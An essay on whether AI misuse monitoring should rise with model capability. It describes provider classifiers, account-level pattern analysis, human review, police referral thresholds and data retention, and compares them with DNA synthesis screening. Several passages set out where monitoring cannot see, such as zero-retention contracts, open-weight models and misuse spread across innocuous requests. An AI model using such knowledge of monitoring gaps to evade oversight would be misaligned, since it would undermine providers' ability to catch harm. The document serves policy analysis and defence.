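# Should AI misuse monitoring increase with model capability? Tiers, thresholds and the record of DNA synthesis screening

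## What AI providers monitor, and what a capability tier is

Misuse monitoring is the work an AI provider does to detect harmful use of its own model. Providers include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They look for fraud, hacking, planned violence, work towards biological weapons and many other kinds of misuse. Some monitoring happens before an answer reaches the user, and some happens days or weeks later, when an investigator reviews stored conversations.

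Some providers now monitor use of their most capable models more closely than use of their older ones. People disagree about whether that should be the rule, where the lines between models should fall, and whether companies or legislators should draw them. The nearest comparison is probably the record of companies that make DNA to order. They have dealt with a similar problem for two decades, because a small share of the sequences a customer might order come from dangerous pathogens.

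### From a single request to a report to the police

Monitoring runs in stages. Each stage takes in more about a user than the one before, and each reaches far fewer users.

Monitoring starts with a classifier, a separate system that labels a request or an answer as possibly harmful. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, a provider can instruct an ordinary language model to judge the text, or train a dedicated model on examples of permitted and forbidden content, which usually costs less to run. It can also use a probe, a small program that reads the main model's internal activity while the model writes its answer. Probes are cheaper still, but they generally need retraining for each new model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes many classifiers running at once, each looking for one kind of harm. When one flags something,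 the company can add cautionary instructions to the conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Setting the sensitivity is difficult because a stricter classifier lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless questions.

A classifier of this sort assesses a single exchange, which is weak evidence of intent. A novelist could have written one flagged prompt, but forty in an afternoon are less likely to be innocent. Providers therefore combine signals across an account. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, scores each customer on how often its classifiers find harmful content, how severe that content is, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated attempts to bypass a model's safeguards through prompting raise the score.

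An account score built from classifier labels can miss misuse made up of requests that each look harmless. In February 2025 Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, gave the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site, or might be running a click farm, a scheme that cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The provider can't tell which from the request alone. The pattern shows only across many requests, so the provider has to analyse stored activity to find it.

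The method that Sumers and colleagues developed at Anthropic works in two passes. First, a language model condenses each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (fragments of words), into a summary of a few hundred. The second pass combines the summaries, usually all those from one user, into a report that describes the overall pattern and lists the exchanges a human should check. Anthropic staff compared the individual summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm was present. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a harm its instructions didn't list. These results are encouraging, but the percentages cover only the first pass. A click farm would show up in the reports on whole patterns of use, and Sumers and colleagues said only that those reports had proved highly reliable in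 practice.

Stored activity also lets a provider compare an account's behavior with its past behavior and with that of other accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives stolen logins as one reason for doing this. A thief using a company's credentials may look like the company until someone compares the new traffic with the company's earlier traffic.

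OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff then read a flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, because automated systems may detect a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case up for deeper investigation. Microsoft uses human review more sparingly, when its automated review is inconclusive or unavailable, and a manager must approve the access. It also warns that detection may be less accurate for customers who have opted out of human review. Human review is slow and expensive, and it lets a stranger read someone's conversation.

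A provider's response to suspected misuse depends on how severe it is. Microsoft emails the customer and usually lets it explain or fix the problem before suspending access, since there may be an innocent explanation that is not in the logs. OpenAI closes the account and any others the same person holds, and it hears appeals. Anthropic has a team that investigates organised misuse. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the team disrupted operations in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies when it thought this appropriate. In the most serious cases, a provider goes to the police, who can find out things the provider cannot, such as whether the user owns a gun.

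One case went through nearly every stage and still ended in a mass shooting. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios of gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees looked at the posts. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the same person carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral.

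Detection and the ban both worked in this case. The decision that mattered was the last one, about when to call the police, and the model's capability had no evident bearing on it. In April 2026 OpenAI described its referral criteria as flexible enough to cover users who never spell out a target, a method and a time. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell from that figure whether it now reports users more readily.

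### Monitoring, refusal and access

Providers can also prevent misuse without monitoring. In refusal training, a developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A refusal may stop the harm, but the provider won't know about it unless another system records it. Providers can also act before any request is made, by limiting who can use a model or a particular ability. A trusted access programme, for example, gives vetted users capabilities that the provider withholds from the public. Monitoring and prevention can overlap, since a classifier that blocks an answer does both.

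OpenAI used all three in preparing its Astra model, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, and widened the context that its monitoring systems use for users it considered high-risk. Only the last of these changes increased monitoring, so a company that announces stricter safeguards for its strongest model may not be monitoring users any more closely.

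### Tiers, thresholds and intensity

A capability tier is a group of models defined by what they can do, with a set of safeguards attached. A threshold is whatever moves a model into a higher tier. It can be a test result, the amount of computing used in training, or somebody's judgement.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, has tiers named High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do this during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

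In September 2026 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. It also had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system, and Astra broke through both. OpenAI then weighed all these results against a definition that uses words such as "many" and "hardened", and no single score decided the classification. Under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

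Monitoring intensity covers how much a provider checks, how long it keeps the material, who may review it, and what it must report. These can change independently. For example, a provider could store conversations for longer while letting fewer people read them.

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, illustrates what a change of tier does. Its thirty developers write billing software for hospitals and use an AI model to check their code. Its contract provides for zero data retention, meaning the AI provider does not store its prompts or outputs. A thief steals a developer's login and uses the model to look for weaknesses in other companies' systems. Each of the thief's questions looks much like Larkfield's own security work.

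If Larkfield uses a model in the low tier, a classifier checks each of the thief's requests and the provider then discards the text. The classifier may catch one, but if it doesn't, the provider has no stored conversation to review. In the high tier, the provider keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, as Anthropic does for what it calls Covered Models. An automated system can then compare the questions arriving at three in the morning with two weeks of Larkfield's daytime traffic, and it raises a flag. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small group of approved reviewers could then read the material, and a log they cannot alter would record each access. The reviewer sees the pattern, and the provider blocks the login.

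This protection burdens Larkfield, though nothing about the firm has changed except the model it chose. Its code, which may contain patients' details, is now stored for a month, and the firm may have to notify the hospitals and amend its contracts with them.

For many other customers, the increase in storage at higher tiers is much smaller. By default, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days on most of the services it sells to developers, whatever the model. Anthropic's consumer plans already stored conversations before the Covered Models rule took effect, so the rule did not change them. The argument about storage in the higher tiers therefore largely concerns organisations that had negotiated exemptions from it.

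### Where the provider cannot look

Under zero data retention, automatic checks still run on each request, but the provider loses the stored conversations that pattern analysis and human review depend on. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

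The same announcement previews a compromise in which automated systems would search for patterns across a customer's interactions, while the content stays in storage the customer controls or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI would see the category and severity of an alert but not the text. Anthropic is introducing a similar arrangement in which alerts go to the customer's own staff. Both designs leave close review of the content to the customer, which seems well suited to a theft like the one at Larkfield but less so to a case where the customer is the culprit.

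Monitoring is even more limited for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Once someone runs a copy on their own machines, the developer receives no requests to classify and has no account to suspend. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still monitor its customers, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that businesses building on such models can install their own classifiers, but a person who means harm has no reason to install one. Any rule that ties monitoring to capability therefore works only where someone other than the user controls access to the model.

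### Policy, contract and law

The reasons a provider monitors at all come from three places, and they differ in who can change them.

Much of what this section describes is company policy. OpenAI wrote its own tiers and threshold for calling the police, and it can change both. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, state that users who break the rules may lose access and that the rules do not replace legal requirements.

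Zero data retention usually depends on a contract, which binds the provider to a particular customer. OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for their own users' compliance with its policies. It may also withdraw the arrangement for particular models if it first warns the affected customer in writing.

Legal duties bind a provider regardless of what it has promised its customers. The clearest example is the duty to report child sexual abuse material, which applies even when a customer's contract forbids storage. For threats of violence, OpenAI's account of Tumbler Ridge refers to the company's own threshold, and Van Dort uses the case to argue for a legal framework for reporting. A 30-day storage rule looks the same to an engineer whether it rests on law, contract or company policy, but a company can quickly drop a rule that is only its own policy.

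There are three positions on whether monitoring should increase with model capability. Supporters argue that it should, because a stronger model can do more damage in the wrong hands and the most serious misuse can be detected only across many requests. Others would base monitoring on the customer and the use instead, since a hospital software firm does not become more dangerous by switching models. Critics of both approaches want providers to store and review no more than they do now, because they doubt that closer monitoring catches enough misuse to justify the records it creates.

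## How DNA synthesis screening grades sequences and customers

Companies that make DNA to order grade each order by its sequence and each buyer by identity and purpose. This resembles monitoring AI by customer and use more closely than monitoring it by model capability.

### What synthesis companies sell

A customer sends a synthesis company a string of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, the building block of DNA and RNA. The company builds a molecule with that sequence and ships it. Short strands can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces take about a week, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), which came out of industry workshops the consortium ran with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Laboratories use these molecules to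 develop vaccines and medicines, among other things.

The US health department warned suppliers in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Federal Register, 2023) that synthesis lets people obtain dangerous viruses without a sample. Scientists had made poliovirus chemically by 2002, which is where Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) begin their history of screening, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat.

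That segment could not have infected anyone. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) says that a piece of pathogen DNA is generally harmless by itself, but that a skilled person might use it to reconstruct a virus or make an existing microbe more dangerous. Synthesis supports one of the two major steps in recreating a known virus, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Screening sales therefore covers only part of the process, and the rest is left to other controls.

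The sale is still a good point for a check because the supplier sees the whole sequence before making anything, knows where the order is going, and can hold it while asking questions. Supply is also fairly concentrated. Members of one industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, represent a majority of the global market, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024).

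Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA and RNA a chokepoint for governing biotechnology. They write for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. One of their conditions for success is that legitimate customers can still buy genetic material cheaply and with little friction. Fully investigating every buyer would violate that condition. Grading avoids this by reserving the slow checks for a small share of orders.

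Some laboratories make DNA on their own premises with a benchtop synthesiser instead of ordering it. The manufacturer cannot know at the time of sale which sequences the buyer will make, so these machines have needed their own rules.

### From order to shipment

Suppose a university virologist orders part of a gene from a virus that the US government regulates. She needs it for a vaccine study.

The supplier's software first compares a customer's sequence with known ones. Five major suppliers founded a consortium in 2009 and agreed on a Harmonized Screening Protocol, which the consortium updated in 2017. The founding announcement, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, sets out the protocol's five core components. The first requires members to check the complete sequence of every synthetic gene order against the consortium's database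 of regulated pathogens.

IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* explains that if the closest match comes from a harmful pathogen, the software flags the order and the supplier's own bioinformatics experts review it. A reviewer may decide that the match means little, perhaps because harmless relatives of the virus carry the same stretch. The virologist's match is real, so the supplier asks who she is, where she works and what the DNA is for. Her answers hold up, and the supplier ships the order.

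EBRC advises suppliers to decline any order containing a sequence of concern when they cannot verify that the customer is legitimate. The 2024 US framework, which the White House science office issued as a condition of federal research funding, asked suppliers to develop criteria for turning orders down. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, it also asked them to report such orders to the relevant authorities, which meant the FBI's local coordinator for weapons of mass destruction where appropriate.

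The United Kingdom's science and technology department (DSIT) has issued similar guidance, which a minister described as voluntary in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) recommends that suppliers follow up a suspicious order with the user first, then report it to the police if the concern remains. An order is suspicious if there are "reasonable grounds for suspecting" illicit use, which include any indication of an inappropriate use, user or destination.

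That threshold is much lower than the one OpenAI applied in the Tumbler Ridge case. A DNA supplier can probably use a lower threshold because it questions the customer before reporting anything, and an honest customer has good reason to answer. An AI provider reviewing a stored conversation usually has to judge intent from the text alone.

### Grading the sequence

Most screening starts from government lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. The 2024 framework used the US list of regulated biological agents and, for international orders, the export control list. A sequence counted as a sequence of concern if it was a "best match" to something on the relevant list.

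Screening software examines the order one short window at a time and finds the best match for each among known sequences from any organism. A window is of concern if its best match belongs to a regulated pathogen, unless an unregulated organism carries the identical sequence. The software relies on best matches because related microbes share a great deal of DNA, and flagging every resemblance to a pathogen would flag many ordinary orders.

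The framework set the window at 200 nucleotides and scheduled a reduction to 50 for October 13, 2026. The UK guidance already recommended 50. A shorter window can detect shorter dangerous fragments, but it presumably also produces more chance matches for the experts to clear. AI providers face a similar tradeoff when they set a classifier's sensitivity.

A genuine match to a listed pathogen may still be harmless, because dangerous bacteria share many genes for basic upkeep with harmless ones. The framework let suppliers exempt a sequence if nobody could reasonably think its function contributed to disease or toxicity. An exempted sequence was still formally a sequence of concern, but the supplier no longer had to verify the buyer's legitimacy. Sequences from regulated viruses could never be exempted, so the virologist would still have had to answer questions.

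EBRC observes that many sequences unique to regulated agents are benign, while some hazardous sequences come from organisms that no list covers. The 2023 health department guidance recommended expanding screening to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as knowledge and methods allow. The 2024 framework asked suppliers to work towards this from October 2026. It suggested they consider how strong the evidence is that a sequence is harmful, how widely its function is known, and how easily someone could misuse it.

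These additions turn a yes-or-no list into something more like a scale. In *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening Regulatory and Guidance*, Gemler, Mukherjee and colleagues built a scale with three levels, which were high for regulated sequences, low for unregulated sequences of concern, and no risk. They used it to measure how much the ambiguities in official documents affect screening. The consortium also has risk levels, and the supplier Elegen says in *Biosecurity Screening* that it assigns every sequence to one of them through automated analysis and manual review.

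The UK guidance adds a grade of sequences for which the buyer must show official paperwork. If a sequence of concern comes from a pathogen or toxin listed in Britain's anti-terrorism law, the supplier must ask for proof that the buyer has notified the Home Office. For DNA that could produce certain live animal pathogens, it must ask for proof of a licence from the health and safety regulator. The supplier doesn't have to assess these buyers entirely by itself, because a public authority already knows about them.

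EBRC would like to grade sequences by what they do. Its workshops discussed a "function of concern" approach and, eventually, one that also considers the cell and environment in which a sequence operates. Grading by function would clear benign sequences that list-based screening flags and catch hazardous ones it misses. It would also be much harder to standardise, because a supplier can look up whether an organism is on a list but may need expert judgement to tell what an unfamiliar gene does. EBRC calls a standard method of determining hazard a significant challenge. AI providers have to judge unfamiliar material all the time, because there is no list of dangerous conversations to check against.

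### Grading the customer

Screening guidance distinguishes a customer's identity from their legitimacy. Identity means that the buyer is who they claim to be, and legitimacy means that they have an acceptable reason to possess what they ordered. Under the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers assessed identity for all orders but verified legitimacy only for those containing a sequence of concern, with some exemptions. The aim, according to ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, was to keep such sequences from people without a legitimate need for them.

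Suppliers can collect the information when a customer opens an account, when the customer places an order, or after a flag. EBRC recommends collecting at least a name, affiliation, address, phone number and email for every order. Some suppliers handle so many orders that they have to automate this step, for example by confirming an email address or checking that the delivery address matches the institution. These checks would stop a careless impostor, but they don't show what an honest-looking customer intends.

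Under the 2024 framework, a supplier that found a sequence of concern in an order had to confirm that the individual customer was affiliated with a legitimate institution, had a legitimate need for the material and raised no red flags. It then had to check the institution's legal standing and whether the institution's work gave it a reason to use synthetic DNA. The supplier also asked whether the buyer was the end user. If the buyer planned to pass the material on, the supplier had to check the recipient's legitimacy too.

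DSIT says a supplier verifying a customer's legitimacy should collect their name, address and a statement of purpose, and request at least one further item, such as the name of the institution's biosafety officer, a publication history, a researcher identifier or a tax registration number. The supplier should keep this information for repeat orders and ask the customer to update it at least every 18 months.

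Most of this evidence comes from belonging to an established institution. The virologist can supply all of it in an email. A competent scientist who has just founded a company may have no biosafety officer and no recent papers, and someone working alone would struggle to pass the US test of affiliation. EBRC found that the information customers provide varies widely in quality and detail, which makes it hard to judge their legitimacy consistently. The problem would be far larger for an AI provider, since many people use AI models as private individuals.

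EBRC has proposed that NIST work with suppliers and biosecurity experts on a matrix that sets how much evidence of legitimacy a customer must provide for each tier of sequence. EBRC did not fill in the matrix, but a low-tier sequence might require an institutional address, and a high-tier one might require confirmation from a biosafety officer. Another option is a certificate that lets a trusted customer order certain types of sequences of concern without repeating the checks each time, similar to what AI companies call trusted access.

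The 2024 framework also planned for suppliers to look across a customer's orders, within a batch and over time, because pieces of DNA that reveal little separately may belong to something of concern. The UK guidance encourages the same practice, and AI providers analyse whole accounts for much the same reason.

Buyers of benchtop machines go through the legitimacy check when they buy, since there is no sequence yet to examine. Under the 2024 framework, manufacturers were to track a machine if it passed to a new user. If they were the only supplier of an ingredient, they were to sell it only to legitimate customers. This restriction applied even to customers who had bought their machines before the rules existed, which gave manufacturers some control over equipment they had already sold.

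### Supplier duties in the policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. It requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that meet its conditions. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats.

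A qualifying supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The health and agriculture departments will publish a list of qualifying suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Manufacturers, synthesis companies and resellers can meet the conditions individually or jointly.

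The biggest change is probably in how compliance is verified. Under the 2024 framework, a supplier chose its own screening software and signed a statement each year that it complied. EBRC reported in January 2025 that suppliers could not measure how well their screening systems performed, so a supplier could sign in good faith and be mistaken. NIST will now set the standards, test both screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks, and maintain the list and the algorithm that determine which sequences are of concern.

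A common list should make grading more consistent. Two suppliers that receive the virologist's order should give it the same grade, although they may still disagree about how well she has proved her purpose. Participants in EBRC's earlier workshops disagreed about who would curate such a list, who would pay for it and how to balance security against access. NSTM-6 assigns curation to NIST.

Under the 2024 framework, suppliers reported orders they found potentially illegitimate. Under the new policy, the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. Federal authorities might therefore learn of the virologist's order even though her supplier cleared it. How often that happens will depend on procedures that NIST has not yet standardised. More reporting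 would help investigators notice a customer who approaches several suppliers, but it would also give them the names of many scientists who have done nothing wrong.

The minimum retention period for screening records and customer interactions rose from three years to eight. Under the 2024 framework, these records included the reasons for a decision about a flagged customer and the exchanges with customers whose orders the supplier accepted. An investigator could use them to work out why a supplier had shipped an order years earlier. Anthropic stores data for Covered Models for only 30 days, but that data includes the full text of ordinary use, most of which no one has flagged.

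The policy requires benchtop machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. The 2024 framework had already asked manufacturers to build screening into their machines from October 2026, so the new element is the outside authorisation.

王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the rule covers only new machines, a limitation that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raised. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for the many devices already in laboratories.

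### Matching the elements to AI monitoring

Biosecurity policy increasingly addresses AI models and synthesis screening together. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers both in one chapter on prevention. The table below pairs the elements of synthesis screening with the closest practice among AI providers.

| Synthesis screening | Closest AI counterpart | How well they match |
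|---|---|---|
| Comparison of each order with sequences of concern | Classifier on each request or answer | Similar purpose, but a classifier judges meaning and has no official list to consult |
| Exemptions for harmless matches | Classifier settings that let harmless questions through | Partial: the 2024 framework gave criteria for exemptions, while AI providers choose their own settings |
| Expert review of a flagged order | Human review of a flagged conversation | Close |
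| Check across one customer's orders | Pattern analysis across an account | Close, where the provider stores activity |
| Identity check on every order | Account registration | Loose: there is no delivery address to confirm |
| Legitimacy check after a flag | Trusted access programme | Partial: vetting comes before use, and only for certain abilities |
| Refusal to ship | Blocked answer or suspended account | Partial: the user keeps any earlier answers |
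| Report to the FBI or police | Referral to the police | Similar, but an AI provider largely sets its own threshold |
| Screening records for eight years | Stored conversations, for 30 days with Covered Models | Loose: one is mainly a record of decisions, the other of content |
| Screener verified by NIST | Provider's own classifier and tests | Weak: the provider usually judges its own system |
| Authorisation of each benchtop job | Classifier check before a hosted model answers | Partial, and absent for open-weight models on a user's own machine |
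| No close equivalent | Capability tier | None |

Synthesis screening grades the order and the buyer, so it has no counterpart to AI capability tiers. Neither the 2024 framework nor the UK guidance subjects all of a company's orders to closer screening just because it can make longer or more accurate DNA than its competitors. A plant gene that matches nothing dangerous gets the same light screening from the most advanced supplier as from the least advanced. By contrast, an AI provider that moves a model into a higher tier may store more data about everyone who uses it, however ordinary their requests.

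DNA suppliers have managed to grade without capability tiers, which could be an argument against using them. But suppliers can do this only because the order itself usually contains a warning sign. The thief at Larkfield may give no such sign, so a system that looked closely only after a suspicious request might never do so. Whether AI providers can follow the suppliers' approach depends largely on how often serious misuse includes at least one request that a classifier can recognise.

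Guidance on benchtop machines comes closest to a capability tier. DSIT recommends that manufacturers sell equipment that can make sequences of concern only to users whose legitimacy they have verified, and a companion guide from ASPR also ties the check to what the equipment can produce. In both cases, the check comes before anyone has made anything. A general-purpose AI model is arguably more like the machine than like a single shipment of DNA, because it too can produce a vast range of things that its developer did not choose.

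The resemblance is limited. A machine's buyer undergoes the extra check once, and NSTM-6 then requires authorisation for each job, which is different from storing everything that all users do. The UK guidance also encourages manufacturers to consider screening methods that don't disclose the contents of an order. OpenAI's planned alerts are similar in that they leave out the customer's text.

The comparison is weakest on what suppliers deliver. A DNA order is a discrete physical good with a fixed sequence that the supplier knows in full before making it. The supplier can delay the order for a few days to ask questions, which is only a modest inconvenience to an honest customer. If the supplier refuses the order, the customer receives nothing from that supplier.

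A conversation with an AI model has none of these properties. It can run for hours and change subject, and the provider cannot know at the start what the user will eventually ask. The same paragraph about how a disease spreads could help a nurse or someone planning an attack, depending on what else the reader knows and wants. Users expect answers in seconds, which leaves no natural point for the provider to ask for a biosafety officer's name. By the time a pattern is clear enough to justify a question, the user may already have read most of the information they wanted.

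## The case for monitoring that rises with capability

Supporters of capability tiers argue that monitoring should depend on what a model could do for a malicious user, because a provider can test that in advance but cannot foresee individual conversations. A stronger model can add more to that user's abilities, and the worst harm they could do with it is greater. Because monitoring is costly, supporters argue that providers should concentrate it on the models that could enable the most harm and monitor customers of weaker models less.

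### From uplift to proportionate monitoring

The argument starts from uplift, the ability a person gains from a model beyond what other sources give. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to vetted users. Before the launch, Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic saw promise for medicine, but also a risk that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is weak evidence about harder steps.

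The evidence on hacking is more direct. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model on general sale, on skills such as turning software flaws into working attacks. At the launch, it also warned that models of this class could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes how the worst outcome grows with a model's capability. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 1 model gives little advantage over a search engine. A Tier 2 model could help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the process through connected equipment without human help. Tier 2 mainly increases the number of people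 who could do serious harm, and Tier 3 adds harms that nobody has prepared for.

There are few public figures on the cost of monitoring. In September 2026 OpenAI began monitoring all external use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model uses tools, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost". A month earlier, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. These systems look for unauthorised actions by the model itself, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of monitoring customers. It also excludes customers' loss of privacy and the time they spend renegotiating contracts.

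As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that ten of a provider's customers intend serious harm and that monitoring would stop half of it. If a weak model lets each of them do $20,000 more damage than they could without it, monitoring prevents $100,000 of damage. If a strong model lets each do $5 million more, monitoring prevents $25 million. If monitoring costs $1 million in either case, it is worth the money only for the strong model.

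The result depends on how much damage the provider's other safeguards do not prevent. If a classifier already blocks 99% of the damage that the strong model makes possible, monitoring prevents only $250,000 of damage, which is less than it costs. Real providers know none of these quantities well. For the rarest and worst outcomes, such as an engineered pandemic, they would have to multiply a very small probability by an enormous loss, and a modest change in either estimate could reverse the result.

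Providers already run classifiers on weaker models and close accounts that break the rules, so exempting these models from extra monitoring would not leave them unmonitored. The dispute is over the storage and review that a provider adds to these measures.

### Anthropic's Covered Models policy

Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy is the fullest public example of this argument in practice. Under it, the company may designate a model as covered if its capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. Examples of such capabilities include software engineering, scientific reasoning, cybersecurity and long agentic tasks. The policy sets no test score for designation, so the decision rests on Anthropic's judgement.

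Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became the first Covered Models the day they launched. (Anthropic suspended access to both later in June and has since restored it.) Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on August 31, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The Fable models are on general sale, and the Mythos models are for approved partners. All six were still Covered Models in late November.

The list of models covered by the rule will probably keep growing, because the threshold is fixed and AI models keep improving. When Anthropic announced the rule, it applied it to the Mythos class and to future models "with similar or higher capability levels". Customers can avoid the rule by staying with an earlier Claude model on its existing terms, but that model will fall further behind the newest ones. If Anthropic never raises the threshold, a rule it wrote for exceptional models could end up covering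 most of what it sells.

The 30-day storage rule also applies to every Covered Model on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to Claude. Otherwise, a customer could avoid the rule by buying the same model from a different seller. On Amazon's and Google's services, the stored data stays in the seller's cloud.

An organisation that buys directly from Anthropic can turn on data storage in one workspace and keep zero data retention in the others. Larkfield, the hypothetical hospital software firm, could use Fable 5 in a workspace that contains no patient details and keep an older model for the rest. This would reduce the loss of privacy, but the firm could not use the stronger model on some of its most sensitive code.

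Automated systems review the stored data by default, and Anthropic's staff can read it only through a controlled route, such as one opened by a flag from those systems. Eligible organisations can add encryption keys that they manage themselves and receive records of who has looked at their data. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it, a safety investigation needs it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic has also promised not to train new models on it. The policy therefore greatly increases how much data Anthropic stores, with a much smaller increase in how much its staff read.

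Anthropic says it stores data because some misuse shows only across many requests. Its examples include espionage by states, data extortion campaigns and persistent attempts to get past its safeguards. This reason is sound, but it applies to models of any strength. The click farm that Sumers and colleagues described, for example, would not need a very capable model. The case for treating Covered Models differently has to rest on the size of the harm. A strong model can carry out more stages of a long attack, so a pattern of misuse that the provider misses could do far more harm.

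In an August 2026 risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that its data-retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It nevertheless called retention essential for catching sophisticated attacks. The company's willingness to lose customers suggests that it believes its own argument, but does not show how much misuse the stored data reveals.

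Anthropic has since softened the rule. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications while the company introduces storage that customers hold themselves. Anthropic can withdraw the option if someone misuses it. The rule only affected organisations with zero data retention, so a broad exemption for them removes much of its effect for now. The option excludes the Mythos models, which fits the proportionality argument fairly well because those models combine the strongest capabilities with the fewest safeguards.

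### The safeguards launched with Claude Fable 5

Besides storage, Anthropic's safeguards for the new tier included a wider set of classifiers for Fable 5, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier detects a request in one of these areas, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user is told. Anthropic prefers this to a refusal because the user still gets help from a capable model.

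The classifiers for biology and chemistry changed the most. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and partly because models had become better at real scientific work. For now, it sends most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It planned to let a small number of vetted researchers use Fable 5 without those restrictions.

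At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic had set them cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and expected them to catch some harmless requests. The rate varies widely between users. Someone drafting contracts may never see the weaker model, while a biologist would see it constantly and lose much of what made the new model worth buying because of the higher tier.

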